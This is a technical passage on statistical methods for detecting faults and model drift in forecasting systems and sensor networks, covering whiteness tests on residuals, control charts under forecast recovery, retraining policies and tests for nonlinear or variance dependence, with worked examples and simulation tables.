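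Some newer methods control false alarms no matter how often the analyst checks. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) presents one called PITMonitor, for probabilistic forecasts in general rather than for sensor networks specifically. It expresses each observed value's position in its forecast distribution as a number between 0 and 1. If the forecast probabilities are right, these numbers are spread evenly. PITMonitor has little power to detect changes soon after it starts, because it first has to learn what a departure from an even spread looks like. The paper recommends it for lasting changes and suggests adding a faster residual-based detector for brief ones, though the combination has weaker guarantees against false alarms.

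### Testing a Kalman filter's innovations

In 1971, Raman Mehra and John Peschon proposed a scheme for detecting faults from a Kalman filter's innovations. The filter calculates how large its innovations should be, so dividing by that standard deviation gives a series that should be white, with mean 0 and variance 1. dos Reis, Garrett and Costa (2013), in *An Innovations Approach to Fault Detection in Sensor Networks*, set out the scheme's tests on $N$ standardized innovations:

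1. Whiteness: about 95% of the autocorrelations should lie within $\pm 1.96/\sqrt N$.
2. Mean: the average should lie within the same band.
3. Variance: the sum of squared deviations from the average should fit a chi-square distribution with $N-1$ degrees of freedom. For 100 innovations, this means a sample variance between 0.74 and 1.30.

A constant offset in an instrument can shift the mean of the innovations, a noisier instrument raises their variance, and a change in the system's dynamics can make them correlated.

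The whiteness test comes first because the other two assume the innovations are white. If the innovations have an autocorrelation of 0.5 at lag one that decays geometrically, their average has three times the variance assumed by the test of the mean. A 5% test would then reject a true mean of zero about 26% of the time.

dos Reis and colleagues, at Portugal's national civil engineering laboratory, applied the scheme to a temperature sensor on a bridge. It took 500 readings a second, and they had about 100,000 of them. Nobody knew in advance whether the data contained a fault. Their filter modelled the temperature signal and its rate of change.

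The innovations looked normal in size. Of these, 225 (0.22%) were more than three standard deviations from zero, compared with the 0.27% expected from Gaussian noise. However, they failed the whiteness test, and the researchers stopped there, as the scheme requires. The autocorrelations had a 20-millisecond cycle, and the spectrum of the readings had small peaks at 50, 150 and 250 Hz. The researchers suspect interference from a nearby railway power line, because that section of the network was poorly grounded when they took the readings.

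This fault was too small to matter in practice, since the interference was within the sensor's accuracy of ±3 millivolts. With 100,000 innovations, the whiteness band is only ±0.006, so the test can detect very weak patterns. The 20-millisecond period, rather than the rejection, revealed the cause. A logger that stored one reading every five minutes could not have shown that cycle.

The researchers also found correlation at short lags and considered it normal for such fast sampling. But a correctly specified filter leaves white innovations at any sampling rate, so this correlation also suggests that the filter's model or noise settings were wrong. They recommend better grounding to reduce the interference or, if that isn't possible, adding the coloured noise to the filter's model. They tested only one sensor and left multi-sensor tests for later work.

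### When the forecaster adapts to the fault

The run lengths in the control chart table assume that a fault shifts the average residual permanently. But most forecasters use recent readings, so a faulty reading soon affects the forecast too. As the forecaster adapts to the faulty readings, the fault's effect on the residuals fades, which is called forecast recovery.

Suppose a reading is 0.95 times the previous reading plus noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the instrument starts reading $1\sigma$ too high. The forecast of the first high reading uses a correct previous reading, so the expected error is $1\sigma$. Every later forecast uses a high reading, which raises the forecast by $0.95\sigma$. The expected error therefore falls to $0.05\sigma$ and stays there, although the instrument still reads $1\sigma$ too high. For any coefficient $\phi$, the lasting expected error is $(1-\phi)$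 times the offset.

Dyer, Adams and Conerly (2002), in *A Simulation Study Of The Impact Of Forecast Recovery For Control Charts*, measured how much this harms monitoring. They set each chart to average 300 checks between false alarms and simulated 10,000 runs for each process. Their combined chart raises an alarm if either the Shewhart or the EWMA statistic crosses its limit. The table shows the average run length after a step of $1\sigma$.

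| Process | Expected errors from the step onwards | Shewhart | EWMA | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient 0.95 | 1.00, 0.05, 0.05, … | 290 | 194 | 242 |
| Coefficient 0.475 | 1.00, 0.53, 0.53, … | 119 | 21 | 29 |
| Coefficient 0.95, with a moving-average term of 0.90 | 1.00, 0.95, 0.91, … falling to 0.50 | 115 | 15 | 21 |

With a coefficient of 0.95, the Shewhart chart takes 290 checks on average to detect a $1\sigma$ step, hardly fewer than the 300 it takes to raise a false alarm. The chart is much more likely to catch a step at the first error than at any later one, but that probability is only 2.5% for a $1\sigma$ step, compared with about 86% for a $4\sigma$ step.

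Dyer and colleagues recommend the combined chart as a compromise between the strengths of the Shewhart and EWMA charts. But their results for a $1\sigma$ step with a coefficient of 0.95 don't show the Shewhart chart's early advantage. The EWMA chart raised an alarm at the first check in 7.1% of runs, almost three times as often as the Shewhart chart. This is odd because one residual barely moves a slow average. Some of the EWMA charts may already have been over the limit when the step occurred.

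A correction based on recent residuals, as discussed in the last section, can speed up recovery. It improves forecasts of the recorded readings but gives the engineer less time to notice that those readings are wrong.

### Ways around forecast recovery

One remedy is to look for the fault's expected trace. Larsen, Stockmarr and colleagues (2019), in *Model Based Level Shift Detection in Autocorrelated Data Streams*, adapted a 1988 method by Ruey Tsay for this. Let $\eta_i$ be the expected error $i$ steps after a shift of size 1, so that $\eta_0 = 1$. For each possible starting time $d$ in a moving window, the chart calculates

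$$\frac{\sum_i \eta_i\, r_{d+i}}{\sqrt{\sum_i \eta_i^2}},$$

and raises an alarm if the largest absolute value exceeds a limit of about 3 to 3.4, depending on the process and the window. The weights match the fault, so errors count most where the fault should be most visible.

The gain depends on how quickly the forecaster recovers. If the forecast is a running average that moves a tenth of the way towards each new reading, the expected errors after a $2\sigma$ step are $2\sigma$, $1.8\sigma$, $1.62\sigma$ and so on. The largest expected error is $2\sigma$, while the matched sum reaches 4.6. With an autoregressive coefficient of 0.95, a $1\sigma$ step gives a matched sum of only 1.1 after 100 readings. Reaching 3 would take about 3,200 readings, or 11 days at five-minute intervals. No choice of weights can do better, because the residuals contain so little evidence of the fault.

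In simulations, Larsen and colleagues compared their matched chart with a CUSUM chart, both set to average 370 checks between false alarms. The CUSUM chart's average delay ranged from 0.57 to about 34 times that of the matched chart, with a median of 0.96, so the two were usually close. The matched chart was far better for large steps in strongly autocorrelated series, but there the largest $k$ they allowed for the CUSUM chart was very small. With a coefficient of 0.95, it was $0.075\sigma$, whereas a first error of $3\sigma$ calls for about $1.5\sigma$. A better-tuned CUSUM chart or a simple Shewhart chart would have closed much of the gap.

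Tang's remedy is a one-sided EWMA chart, which detects only increases. With a coefficient of 0.9, a $1\sigma$ step and $\lambda = 0.1$, it reduces the average delay from 261 checks to 185. This helps when the engineer knows which direction of error to expect, but 185 checks is still a long delay.

Another option is to monitor the raw readings, because an offset remains in them after it fades from the residuals. Zhang (1999), in *Comparisons of Control Charts for Autocorrelated Data*, notes that a Shewhart chart on residuals is sometimes much worse at detecting shifts than charts on the readings themselves. For example, suppose an instrument's error grows by $0.01\sigma$ at each reading. After 1,000 readings, the error is $10\sigma$. If the coefficient is 0.95, that is 3.1 times the normal standard deviation of the readings, but the expected residual is only $0.5\sigma$.

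Charts on raw readings need wider limits. With a coefficient of 0.95 and $\lambda = 0.2$, an EWMA of the readings has 2.7 times the standard deviation that the formula for independent data gives. The EWMA would cross three-sigma limits from that formula about 27% of the time without any fault. Zhang's EWMAST chart corrects the limits using the estimated autocorrelation. Traffic and electricity readings also follow daily cycles, so the chart has to compare each reading with the usual value for that hour.

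In a sensor network, another remedy is to make a second forecast for each detector using only its neighbours' readings. A fault in the detector never enters this forecast, so the forecast error doesn't fade. The second forecast is less accurate than the main one, but its purpose is to check the detector.

### Alarms on change from a baseline

So far, we have assumed that the residuals are white when nothing is wrong. Real forecasters rarely achieve this, so a rule that compares each day's statistic with zero would raise an alarm every day.

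The alternative is to measure the normal level of correlation and watch for changes. Suppose a network's spatial correlation score, the average sign on its edges, is 0.12 on ordinary days. The engineer records the score over several weeks of stable operation after training and calculates its mean and day-to-day standard deviation. An alarm then means the score has moved well outside its usual range.

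The standard deviation has to come from these daily scores, not from the formula for white residuals. On the Los Angeles network, a day of five-minute readings gives about 436,000 spatial edge signs, and the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.0015. A score of 0.125 would then be more than three standard deviations above 0.12. If rain, accidents and holidays normally move the score by 0.02 from day to day, 0.125 is ordinary and a sensible upper limit is 0.18.

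A short baseline makes false alarms more common because the mean and standard deviation estimated from it are less certain. With 28 days of Gaussian scores, three-sigma limits give a false alarm about every 150 days instead of every 370.

Moving the baseline forward each day causes a form of forecast recovery. If the score rises by 0.001 a day, it stays only about 0.015 above the average of the previous 28 days, so the alarm never sounds. With a fixed baseline, the score reaches the upper limit of 0.18 after 60 days.

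*DriftGuard* (Alam, Rahman and Sadeqa, 2026), a system for retail sales forecasts, compares accuracy with a baseline by dividing the recent RMSE by the RMSE from a stable period. It combines this ratio with a CUSUM chart on the residuals, a neural network that looks for unusual residuals, and tests for changes in the model's inputs. An alarm requires three of the four detectors to agree. The first three all use the residuals and can react to the same disturbance, which limits how much this rule reduces false alarms.

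Alam and colleagues added artificial changes to Walmart sales data and report that the system detected 97.8% of them, after 4.2 days on average. Its false positive rate was 3.2%, which they say means about one unnecessary retraining a month. That frequency is consistent with one check a day for the whole system. If 207 detectors each had a daily check with the same rate, the network would have six or seven false alarms a day.

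### Late and revised readings

Live monitoring uses data that may be incomplete. A reading can arrive an hour late, or an operator can correct it the next day. If the database repeats an old value in the meantime, the residuals look correlated, as they did in the gaps in METR-LA.

Kazemzadeh and Naderi (2026), in *Phorecaster 365*, propose rules for a similar problem in pharmaceutical sales, where returns and corrected invoices arrive after the forecast. Their design stores each forecast with the data that was available when it was issued. It calculates accuracy only once the actual figures are final, and a later correction creates a new version of the data instead of overwriting the old one. They have tested the forecasting part only on synthetic data, so the paper doesn't show that these rules improve monitoring.

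Some checks on a sensor network can wait for final readings more easily than others. A correlation test that needs 24 days loses little by waiting one more day. A chart that looks for sudden jumps can't wait a day, so it has to use provisional readings and leave out those marked as filled in.

Saved inputs also help locate a problem. An engineer can rerun the forecaster on the corrected readings and compare the new residuals with the original ones. If the leftover correlation disappears, the data feed was probably at fault; otherwise, the cause lies in the model, the process or an uncorrected instrument error. Accuracy reports should still use the original forecasts, because those are what users received.

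### Faulty sensor, changed process or stale model

An alarm doesn't show what caused it. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026), a review of simulations kept in sync with physical equipment, lists possible causes of drift including sensor degradation, ageing machinery, environmental disturbances and new operating conditions.

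The pattern of residuals across linked sensors can separate some of these causes. In the earlier two-sensor example, A is white noise and B is 0.6 times A's previous value plus its own noise. Suppose the forecaster uses this rule correctly. The table shows how different changes affect the residuals. Its last column gives the correlation between B's residual and A's previous residual, after subtracting the means.

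| Change | Mean residual at A | Mean residual at B, one step later | Lagged correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's instrument reads 2 too high | 2 | −1.2 | 0 |
| The true value at A rises by 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B's instrument reads 2 too high | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| The link from A to B weakens from 0.6 to 0.3 | 0 | 0 | −0.29 |

When A's instrument reads too high, the forecaster predicts a rise at B that doesn't happen, whereas a real rise at A is followed by the predicted rise at B. If the link between A and B weakens, the mean residuals at both sensors stay at zero, so only a correlation test can detect the change. In that case the model is stale, meaning that the instruments work but the forecaster's rule no longer describes the data.

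Gustafsson's *Statistical Signal Processing Approaches to Fault Detection* gives a rule for diagnosing faults from such patterns. The engineer calculates in advance the direction in which each fault would push the residuals, then, after an alarm, chooses the fault whose direction is closest to the observed one. In the example, the directions for a faulty instrument at A and a real change at A are 31 degrees apart. By Gustafsson's formula, the rule would misclassify this instrument fault as a real change about 27% of the time with one reading, but only 0.1% of the time with the average of 25 readings.

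The method works only for faults the engineer has thought of, and different faults can push the residuals in the same direction. In Gustafsson's example of an F-16 aircraft with six possible faults, the rule could not detect one of them and often confused two others.

Checking the instrument often takes less work than changing the model. *Detecting Explanatory Insufficiency in Learned Representations* (2026) gives a hypothetical case in which a forecaster's errors rise after a technician replaces a sensor. The errors have a clear pattern, but recalibration reveals a constant offset in the new sensor. Correcting the offset restores the original residuals, so the model doesn't need to change.

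### Retraining and its limits

If the model is stale, the simplest response is to reset the alarm limits using recent errors. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) tested this on industrial sensor data from 2017 and 2019. The false alarm rate rose over time, and a few sensors raised alarms repeatedly. Resetting the limits lowered the rate and was easier than retraining, but with the rate under control the models found only two of six attacks. The paper concludes that retraining is more reliable when the relation between the sensors has changed.

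Wider limits make real faults harder to detect. If the spread of the residuals doubles and the engineer doubles the limits to match, a fault that was four standard deviations in size is now two. With three-sigma limits, the chance of catching it at one check falls from 84% to 16%.

Retraining can follow a schedule or an alarm. *Prepared for the Unknown* (Poenaru-Olaru, van 't Hof and colleagues, 2025) compared the two for forecasts of processor and memory use on eight servers at the bank ING. The alarm came from a detector that compares features such as variance and autocorrelation between the latest two weeks of data and an eight-week reference period, and doesn't use the forecast errors. Retraining only after an alarm meant 50% to 67% fewer retrainings than retraining monthly. Its forecasts were more accurate than those from monthly retraining for seven of the 16 series, less accurate for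 eight and equally accurate for one.

Most differences were small, but on one server, whose load changed often and briefly, the errors rose by 5.7% for processor use and 19.2% for memory. The detector has to collect new reference data after each alarm, and it probably missed changes while doing so. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues suggest keeping scheduled retraining for series like this. They also had to join the data across gaps because the detector can't handle missing values, and they warn that many gaps could cause false alarms.

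Gustafsson describes a faster response, in which an alarm temporarily makes the model adapt more quickly. In a system that estimates road friction from wheel speeds, a slow filter was accurate but took too long to react to a slippery road, and a fast one was too noisy. A slow filter that sped up after a CUSUM alarm solved both problems. This also reduces forecast recovery, because the model adapts slowly until the alarm sounds.

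Adapting the model is the wrong response to a faulty sensor. If a sensor reads 5 miles per hour too high and the team retrains on its readings, the new model will learn the offset. The residuals will look normal again and the alarm will stop, but the forecasts for that sensor will still be 5 miles per hour too high.

Kazemzadeh and Naderi treat a retrained model as a candidate that a person has to approve. Their design compares it with the current model and a simple fallback, both overall and on important subsets of the data. It also keeps the old model, with its input definitions and calibration, so the team can go back to it. On a sensor network, the approved model needs a new baseline for the correlation score, because changing the model can shift the score even when the roads and instruments have not changed.

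## Residuals that are uncorrelated but still predictable

A forecaster can pass every whiteness test and still be far from the best possible. A theorem by Herman Wold, whose 1938 dissertation is the origin of the innovations idea, shows how little white residuals prove. For any series with a constant mean, variance and autocovariances, it states that

$$x_t = \mu_t + e_t + b_1 e_{t-1} + b_2 e_{t-2} + \cdots,$$

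where $e_t$ is white noise, the squares of the coefficients have a finite sum, and $\mu_t$ is a part that a linear formula predicts exactly from the past, such as a constant or a perfectly regular cycle. The $e_t$ are the errors of the best linear forecast from the series' own past. The theorem holds whatever process generates the readings, so the best linear forecast leaves white residuals even if the process is strongly nonlinear or depends on something that nobody recorded. White residuals therefore show only that the forecaster has used up the linear information in that past.

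An extreme case is a series in which each reading is $4x(1-x)$, where $x$ is the previous one. Starting from 0.2, it runs 0.64, 0.92, 0.29, 0.82 and so on. Its autocorrelation is zero at every lag, and the best linear forecast is always the average, 0.5, with an error variance of 0.125, yet the formula predicts every reading exactly. The AZ-whiteness test doesn't detect this dependence, because the signs of the deviations from 0.5 behave like independent flips of a fair coin.

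Autocorrelation can be a poor guide to what a flexible model can forecast on real data, too. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Accuracy Law for Deep Time Series Forecasters*, trained five neural forecasters on each of 940 series. The lowest error on each series had no significant relation with any of three classical measures of predictability, including how quickly the autocorrelation fades. This evidence is indirect because the series were raw data, not residuals.

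*Spatially-informed transformers* interprets a lack of spatial pattern in the residuals as "leaving only irreducible measurement noise". This doesn't follow. The residuals are white in each of the next three examples, yet a much better point forecast exists in two of them.

### An input the forecaster never receives

Suppose a river gauge stands downstream of a dam, and the operators vary the daily release in a way that past releases don't predict. Let $u_t$ be the release, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, and let the gauge reading, as a deviation from its average, be

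$$y_t = 0.8\,u_{t-1} + e_t,$$

where $e_t$ is noise with variance 1. A forecaster that reads only the gauge can do no better than the average. Its residuals are white, with variance $0.64 + 1 = 1.64$. Adding yesterday's release to the model reduces the error variance to 1, a cut of 39%. If the releases and the noise are independent over time, so are the residuals, and no test on the gauge's residuals alone can detect the missing input, however long the record.

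Correlating the residuals with past inputs can reveal the missed dependency. Engineers routinely do this alongside a whiteness test in system identification, which builds models from a system's recorded inputs and outputs. Here the correlation is $0.8/\sqrt{1.64} = 0.62$, and 20 daily readings detect it about 85% of the time. Searching 50 candidate inputs at ten lags each means testing 500 correlations, which requires a limit of about 3.9 standard deviations, but only 45 readings are needed for 80% power. The main difficulty is that someone has to think of the input and have a record of it.

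Many inputs, such as temperature, are autocorrelated. If the residuals are white, each correlation between the input and the residuals still has a variance of about $1/n$, but the values at neighbouring lags are correlated with each other, so $n$ times the sum of their squares no longer follows the usual chi-squared distribution. In 1976 Larry Haugh proposed whitening both series first and correlating what remains.

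The direction in time also matters. If the operators react to the river level, today's residual will correlate with tomorrow's release. This feedback from the gauge to the dam doesn't mean the forecaster has missed anything.

Residuals can also correlate with one input because the model handles another input badly. Lee and Zhang (2026), in *Testing Conditional Mean Independence*, simulated a reading that depends on the square of one predictor, and included a second predictor that has no effect of its own but has a correlation of 0.25 with the first. At a nominal level of 5%, a test that assumes the first predictor's effect is linear wrongly flagged the second predictor in 13% of records with 100 observations and 26% of those with 200.

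Curved effects cause the opposite error as well. Electricity demand rises in both cold and hot weather, so a model's residuals can have no correlation with temperature even if temperature explains much of them. Lee and Zhang's own test covers this case. It first fits a smooth curve for the predictors already in the model and takes the residuals $e$. It then estimates

$$-E\big[(e - E(e))\,(e' - E(e'))\;\lVert W - W'\rVert\big],$$

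where $W$ contains the existing predictors and the candidate, and the prime marks a second, independent observation. If observations with similar predictors tend to have similar residuals, the products are mostly positive at small distances and negative at large ones, and the minus sign makes the result positive. The quantity, called the martingale difference divergence, is zero exactly when the residual's mean doesn't depend on $W$. To get a critical value, the method recalculates the statistic 499 times with random weights on the residuals.

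In one of their simulations, the candidate would remove 5.9% of the error variance. The table shows how often each test detected the candidate across 500 simulated records. The last row is calculated for a test that correctly assumes the effects are linear.

| Test at the 5% level | 100 observations | 200 observations |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and Zhang | 58% | 90% |
| Boosted trees, with part of the data held out | 29% | 60% |
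| Partial correlation (calculated) | 68% | 94% |

So a test for any effect on the mean, straight or curved, lost little power here. Its false alarm rate was 3.6% with 100 observations and 5.6% with 200, whereas the tree-based test gave false alarms in 16% and 20% of records. At a nominal level of 1%, however, the false alarm rate of Lee and Zhang's test was often two or three times too high.

Their theory assumes independent observations and noise that is independent of the predictors. Sensor data usually break both assumptions, because consecutive readings resemble each other and errors grow during storms or traffic jams. An analyst could reduce the problem by using readings far apart in time and dividing each residual by its expected spread.

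### Two sensors that matter only together

In the second example the forecaster has all the relevant readings but uses them one at a time. Sensors A and B record independent white noise with variance 1, and sensor C responds to their product:

$$C_t = 0.7\,A_{t-1}B_{t-1} + e_t,$$

where $e_t$ again has variance 1. C tends to be high when A and B were both high or both low, and low when they differed.

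The covariance between C and A's previous reading is $0.7\,E(A^2B) = 0.7\,E(A^2)\,E(B) = 0$. The same calculation gives zero for B, and every other pair of sensors is also uncorrelated at every lag. A linear forecaster therefore predicts each sensor's average, and its residuals pass Ljung-Box, Hosking's multivariate test and the AZ-whiteness test. But a forecast that includes the product of A and B removes 0.49 of C's variance of 1.49, or 33%.

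The direct check is to correlate C's residual with the product $A_{t-1}B_{t-1}$, which gives 0.57, but the analyst must first find the right product. A network of 207 detectors has 21,321 pairs, and testing each product against each detector takes 4.4 million correlations per lag. Keeping the chance of any false alarm below 5% then requires a limit of about 5.7 standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.57, the expected statistic passes this limit after about 100 readings, or a little over eight hours at five-minute intervals. If the coefficient were 0.1 instead of 0.7, it would take about 3,300 readings, or 390 if the analyst had named the product in advance.

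Chang and colleagues designed their martingale-difference test for searches of this kind. The user supplies a function $\phi$ that turns the readings at one time into a list of numbers, and the test checks whether any number on the list has a nonzero covariance with any sensor's later value. At each lag it takes the largest covariance, then it adds up the squares of these maxima over the lags:

$$T_n = n\sum_{j=1}^{K} \max\lvert\hat\gamma_j\rvert^2,$$

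where $\hat\gamma_j$ contains all the covariances at lag $j$. Critical values come from simulated Gaussian variables with the same estimated covariances, so the method remains valid when the list is much longer than the record. It also allows a changing variance, which suits traffic and wind.

The choice of $\phi$ determines what the test can find. With $\phi(x) = x$, it is a white-noise test. For the $4x(1-x)$ series, adding the squared deviations from the mean to $\phi$ is enough, because each deviation has a correlation of exactly −1 with the square of the previous one. The squares don't help with sensor C, because $E(A^2C)$ is also zero, so $\phi$ has to include the product of A and B.

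Squared residuals can mislead an analyst here. If A and B are Gaussian, the square of C has a correlation of 0.29 with the square of A's previous reading, because an extreme value at A makes an extreme value at C more likely. This looks like a change in C's variance, and an analyst who treated it as one would widen C's prediction intervals after unusual readings at A and miss a better forecast that could remove a third of the error variance.

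### Errors whose size is predictable

In the third example the variance really does change. Robert Engle's 1982 model, called ARCH (autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity), lets the variance of each error depend on the size of earlier errors. A simple version is

$$r_t = \sigma_t z_t, \qquad \sigma_t^2 = 0.5 + 0.5\,r_{t-1}^2,$$

where the $z_t$ are independent and standard normal. The expected value of the next residual is zero whatever the past, so no change to the point forecast can reduce the squared error. The overall variance is 1, and a forecaster that ignores the pattern would give every forecast the same 95% interval of ±1.96. The table shows how well that interval works.

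| Last residual | Standard deviation of the next | Correct 95% interval | Readings inside ±1.96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | ±1.39 | 99.4% |
| 1 | 1.00 | ±1.96 | 95% |
| 3 | 2.24 | ±4.38 | 62% |

The interval fails most often just after a large error, when a grid operator or a traffic controller is likely to need it most.

The McLeod-Li test (1983) applies the Ljung-Box formula to the squared residuals. In this example the squares have an autocorrelation of 0.5 at lag one, which a few hundred readings are usually enough to detect. Engle's test regresses each squared residual on earlier ones. Both tests are quick to run, and a rejection is also a sign that the ordinary Ljung-Box test may give false alarms.

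Wind-speed residuals often show this pattern. Meli Chrisko and Otto (2026), in *Spatiotemporal dynamics of wind-speed volatility*, studied daily averages from 141 stations in northern Italy between 2016 and 2021, at heights of 10 and 100 metres. For each station they removed the trend and the seasonal pattern, then forecast each day from the day before. At the station they plot, the residuals have little autocorrelation, but their squares are clearly autocorrelated. Engle's test rejected constant variance at about 91% of stations at 10 metres and at all of them at 100 metres.

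They then fitted GARCH, an extension of ARCH in which the variance also depends on its own previous value. They divided the residuals by the predicted standard deviations and ran Ljung-Box tests on the squares of the results over ten lags. At each height, 86.5% of stations passed. About 95% should pass if the model is right, so GARCH seems to have captured the changing variance at most stations but not all.

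Only 81.6% of stations at 10 metres and 77.3% at 100 metres passed the same tests on the scaled residuals themselves, which suggests that a forecast from the previous day alone is too simple at some stations. With 20 lags, the pass rate at 10 metres rose to 97.9%, probably because the extra lags made the test less sensitive.

Meli Chrisko and Otto also found that the best variance model depended on the forecast of the mean. When that forecast left spatial dependence in the residuals, flexible local variance models predicted volatility better. When it accounted for neighbouring stations, simpler distance-based models were the most reliable. This is consistent with sensor C, where a relation missing from the mean looked like a change in variance. Improving the point forecast before modelling the variance therefore makes sense.

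### Tests for any kind of dependence

Several tests don't require the analyst to say what kind of relation to look for. The BDS test, which William Brock, Davis Dechert and José Scheinkman proposed in 1987, counts how often residuals come close to one another. Suppose two residuals picked at random lie within a chosen distance of each other 40% of the time. If the residuals are independent, two pairs of consecutive residuals should be that close in both positions $0.4^2$, or 16%, of the time. A clearly higher share means that similar values tend to follow similar values. This is always true of the $4x(1-x)$ series, so the test easily detects its dependence.

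Yongmiao Hong's generalised spectrum (1999) extends the autocorrelation function. It replaces each residual $r$ with the wave $e^{iur}$ and measures the covariance between waves at different times, over all frequencies $u$ and many lags. If two residuals depend on each other in any way, some pair of their waves has a nonzero covariance. A variant leaves the current residual untransformed, so it tests only whether that residual's mean is predictable.

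Distance correlation and kernel tests compare the residuals at pairs of times. If two times with similar pasts also tend to have similar presents, the series depends on its past. *Testing for Serial Independence via Auto Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion* (Li, Xu and Zhou, 2026) measures similarity with a kernel, a function that falls from 1 towards 0 as two sets of residuals become less alike. The test can treat the whole network's residuals at one time as a single object. With a different kernel, the statistic is the same as distance covariance, the unscaled version of distance correlation.

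The simulations used two kinds of dependence. In the first, each value is the product of the last three noise terms, so it is uncorrelated with earlier values. In the second, each value is 0.3 times the previous one plus noise. The table shows how often tests at lag one rejected independence at the 5% level in 1,000 records of 100 time points with Gaussian noise.

| Number of series | Product: Laplacian kernel | Product: distance covariance | Linear: Laplacian kernel | Linear: distance covariance |
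|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0% | 55.9% | 46.2% | 75.0% |
| 10 | 98.5% | 48.9% | 96.8% | 98.1% |
| 40 | 87.4% | 26.6% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 160 | 65.1% | 12.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

For a single series with linear dependence, an ordinary autocorrelation test would have a power of about 85%, higher than either general test, because it is designed for that task. As the number of series grows, the general tests become better at detecting linear dependence but worse at detecting nonlinear dependence. Li, Xu and Zhou explain that distances between long lists of numbers become nearly equal, which hides the nonlinear signal. With very heavy-tailed noise, the pattern reversed for distance covariance, and the Laplacian kernel detected the product dependence in every record with five or more series.

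In the product columns, the tests detect that large values follow large ones, as in the ARCH example. Even high power there would not help improve a point forecast, because the newest noise term in each product has a mean of zero and is independent of the past, so the best point forecast is always zero.

Li, Xu and Zhou also report a real case in which a test of the mean and a test of independence gave different results. They treated the path of a Chinese share index on each of 241 trading days in 2024 as one curve. A test for a predictable mean gave a p-value of 0.54, while their Gaussian-kernel test of independence gave 0.018 at lag one. The mean of the next day's curve seems to be unpredictable, but some other feature of the curve is predictable.

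Their second case shows the limits of checking squares. They fitted a model of changing variance to 962 days of returns on credit default swaps, which insure against a borrower's default. The model passed a test on the squared overall size of the residuals, with p-values of 0.25 and 0.28, but the kernel and distance-covariance tests all had p-values of 0.012 or less. The cause is unclear because the kernel test assumes that the data's distribution stays constant, so a gradual change over those years could also produce a rejection.

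Traffic sensors would have the same difficulty. Their residuals are small at three in the morning and large in the rush hour, so consecutive residuals have a similar spread, and a test on a long record will reject independence even if the forecaster is perfect. Dividing each residual by the usual spread for that hour removes this cause of dependence.

Li, Xu and Zhou's method can also be slow. When the residuals come from the data used to fit the model, it generates artificial records, 1,000 in their applications, and refits the model to each one. If a neural network takes an hour to train, the refitting would take about six weeks. Using residuals from held-out data avoids most of this problem, as it does for the Ljung-Box test.

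The next table shows which tests would detect the missed dependency in each of the three examples, assuming that the omitted input was recorded and the inputs and noise are independent over time.

| Test | Omitted input | Product of two sensors | Changing variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with past inputs | Yes | Only if the analyst adds the product as an input | No |
| McLeod-Li on each sensor | No | No | Yes |
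| BDS or Hong's spectrum on each sensor | No | No | Yes |
| Kernel or distance test on all series together | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chang and colleagues | Yes, if the input is one of the series | Only if $\phi$ includes the product | No |
| Lee and Zhang | Yes | Yes, if A and B are tested together | No |

The McLeod-Li and BDS tests miss the dependence in the first two examples because the residuals of the gauge and of sensor C, taken alone, are independent over time. The "No" entries for the tests of the mean in the last column are correct because the mean forecast in that example is already optimal. Only the kernel and distance tests detect the dependence in all three examples, but they don't show whether the mean or only the variance is predictable.

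### The price of a broad test

Chang and colleagues ask the user for $\phi$ because of the objection that catch-all tests can have very low power. The strength of this objection depends on how the test combines the evidence.

Suppose an analyst lists possible relations, exactly one of which is real. The table gives the number of readings needed for 80% power at the 5% level, as a multiple of the number needed to test the real relation alone. It assumes that the evidence for each relation is approximately normal and independent of the evidence for the others.

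| Relations on the list | Adding up all the squares | Using only the largest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 5.2 | 2.4 |
| 4.4 million | 940 | 5.5 |

The objection therefore holds for tests that add up all the values, but is much weaker against tests that use the largest value. Searching all 4.4 million combinations of a product and a detector takes less than six times as many readings as testing only the right one. If thousands of the relations were real but weak, the sum would be the better choice, as it was for ordinary correlations. Kernel tests on a whole network also pool the evidence into one number, which is consistent with their loss of power in the product simulation as the number of series grew.

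Another response is to make the pooled test more stable. Giancaterini, Hecq and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinkage Regularization for (Non)Linear Serial Dependence Test*, use regularization to extend a test for linear and nonlinear dependence to large numbers of series. This addresses the problem of having many series and few readings, but the test's power is still spread over many possible relations.

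A long record leaves enough power to find small correlations even when the search covers many products. With the 6,850 time steps of the METR-LA test set, a search over every product of two detectors would have 80% power to find a correlation of about 0.08. A correlation too small to detect at that power would explain less than about 0.6% of one detector's error variance. Adding every product of three detectors raises the number of correlations to about 300 million per lag but the detectable correlation only to about 0.09, so the larger difficulty is computation, which takes about two trillion multiplications per lag. Products also have heavy tails, so a single extreme moment can produce a large correlation by chance. The critical value should therefore come from a simulation that reflects those tails, because limits from the normal distribution would be too low.

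## Correlations the test does not look at or cancels out

Whiteness tests can also miss linear correlation. The AZ-whiteness test of Zambon and Alippi sums only over pairs of residuals joined by an edge, so it leaves out correlation between unconnected residuals, and positive and negative correlations in the sum offset each other.

### Pairs that have no edge

The default graph has no edges between different sensors at different times. In the two-sensor example, where the forecaster ignores A's effect on B's next reading, the residuals have these correlations:

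| Pair of residuals | Correlation | Edge in the default graph |
|---|---|---|
| A and B at the same time | 0 | Yes |
| A and A one step later | 0 | Yes |
| B and B one step later | 0 | Yes |
| A and B one step later | 0.51 | No |

The only correlated pair has no edge, so the expected value of the spatial, temporal and combined statistics is zero, however long the record is. The combined test still rejects about 11.5% of the time at a nominal level of 5%, because the edge signs depend on each other. Multiplying the sign on A's temporal edge by the sign on the next same-time edge gives the sign of the correlated pair. A longer record doesn't raise the rejection rate. If the graph had an edge for this pair, the expected statistic on that edge would be 5.8 after one day of five-minute readings.

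In the first version of their paper, Zambon and Alippi argue that neighbouring sensors should show the strongest dependency, because correlation usually fades with distance in the graph. This can be false when effects are lagged. B's residual is two edges away from the A residual it depends on, and it is uncorrelated with every residual one edge away.

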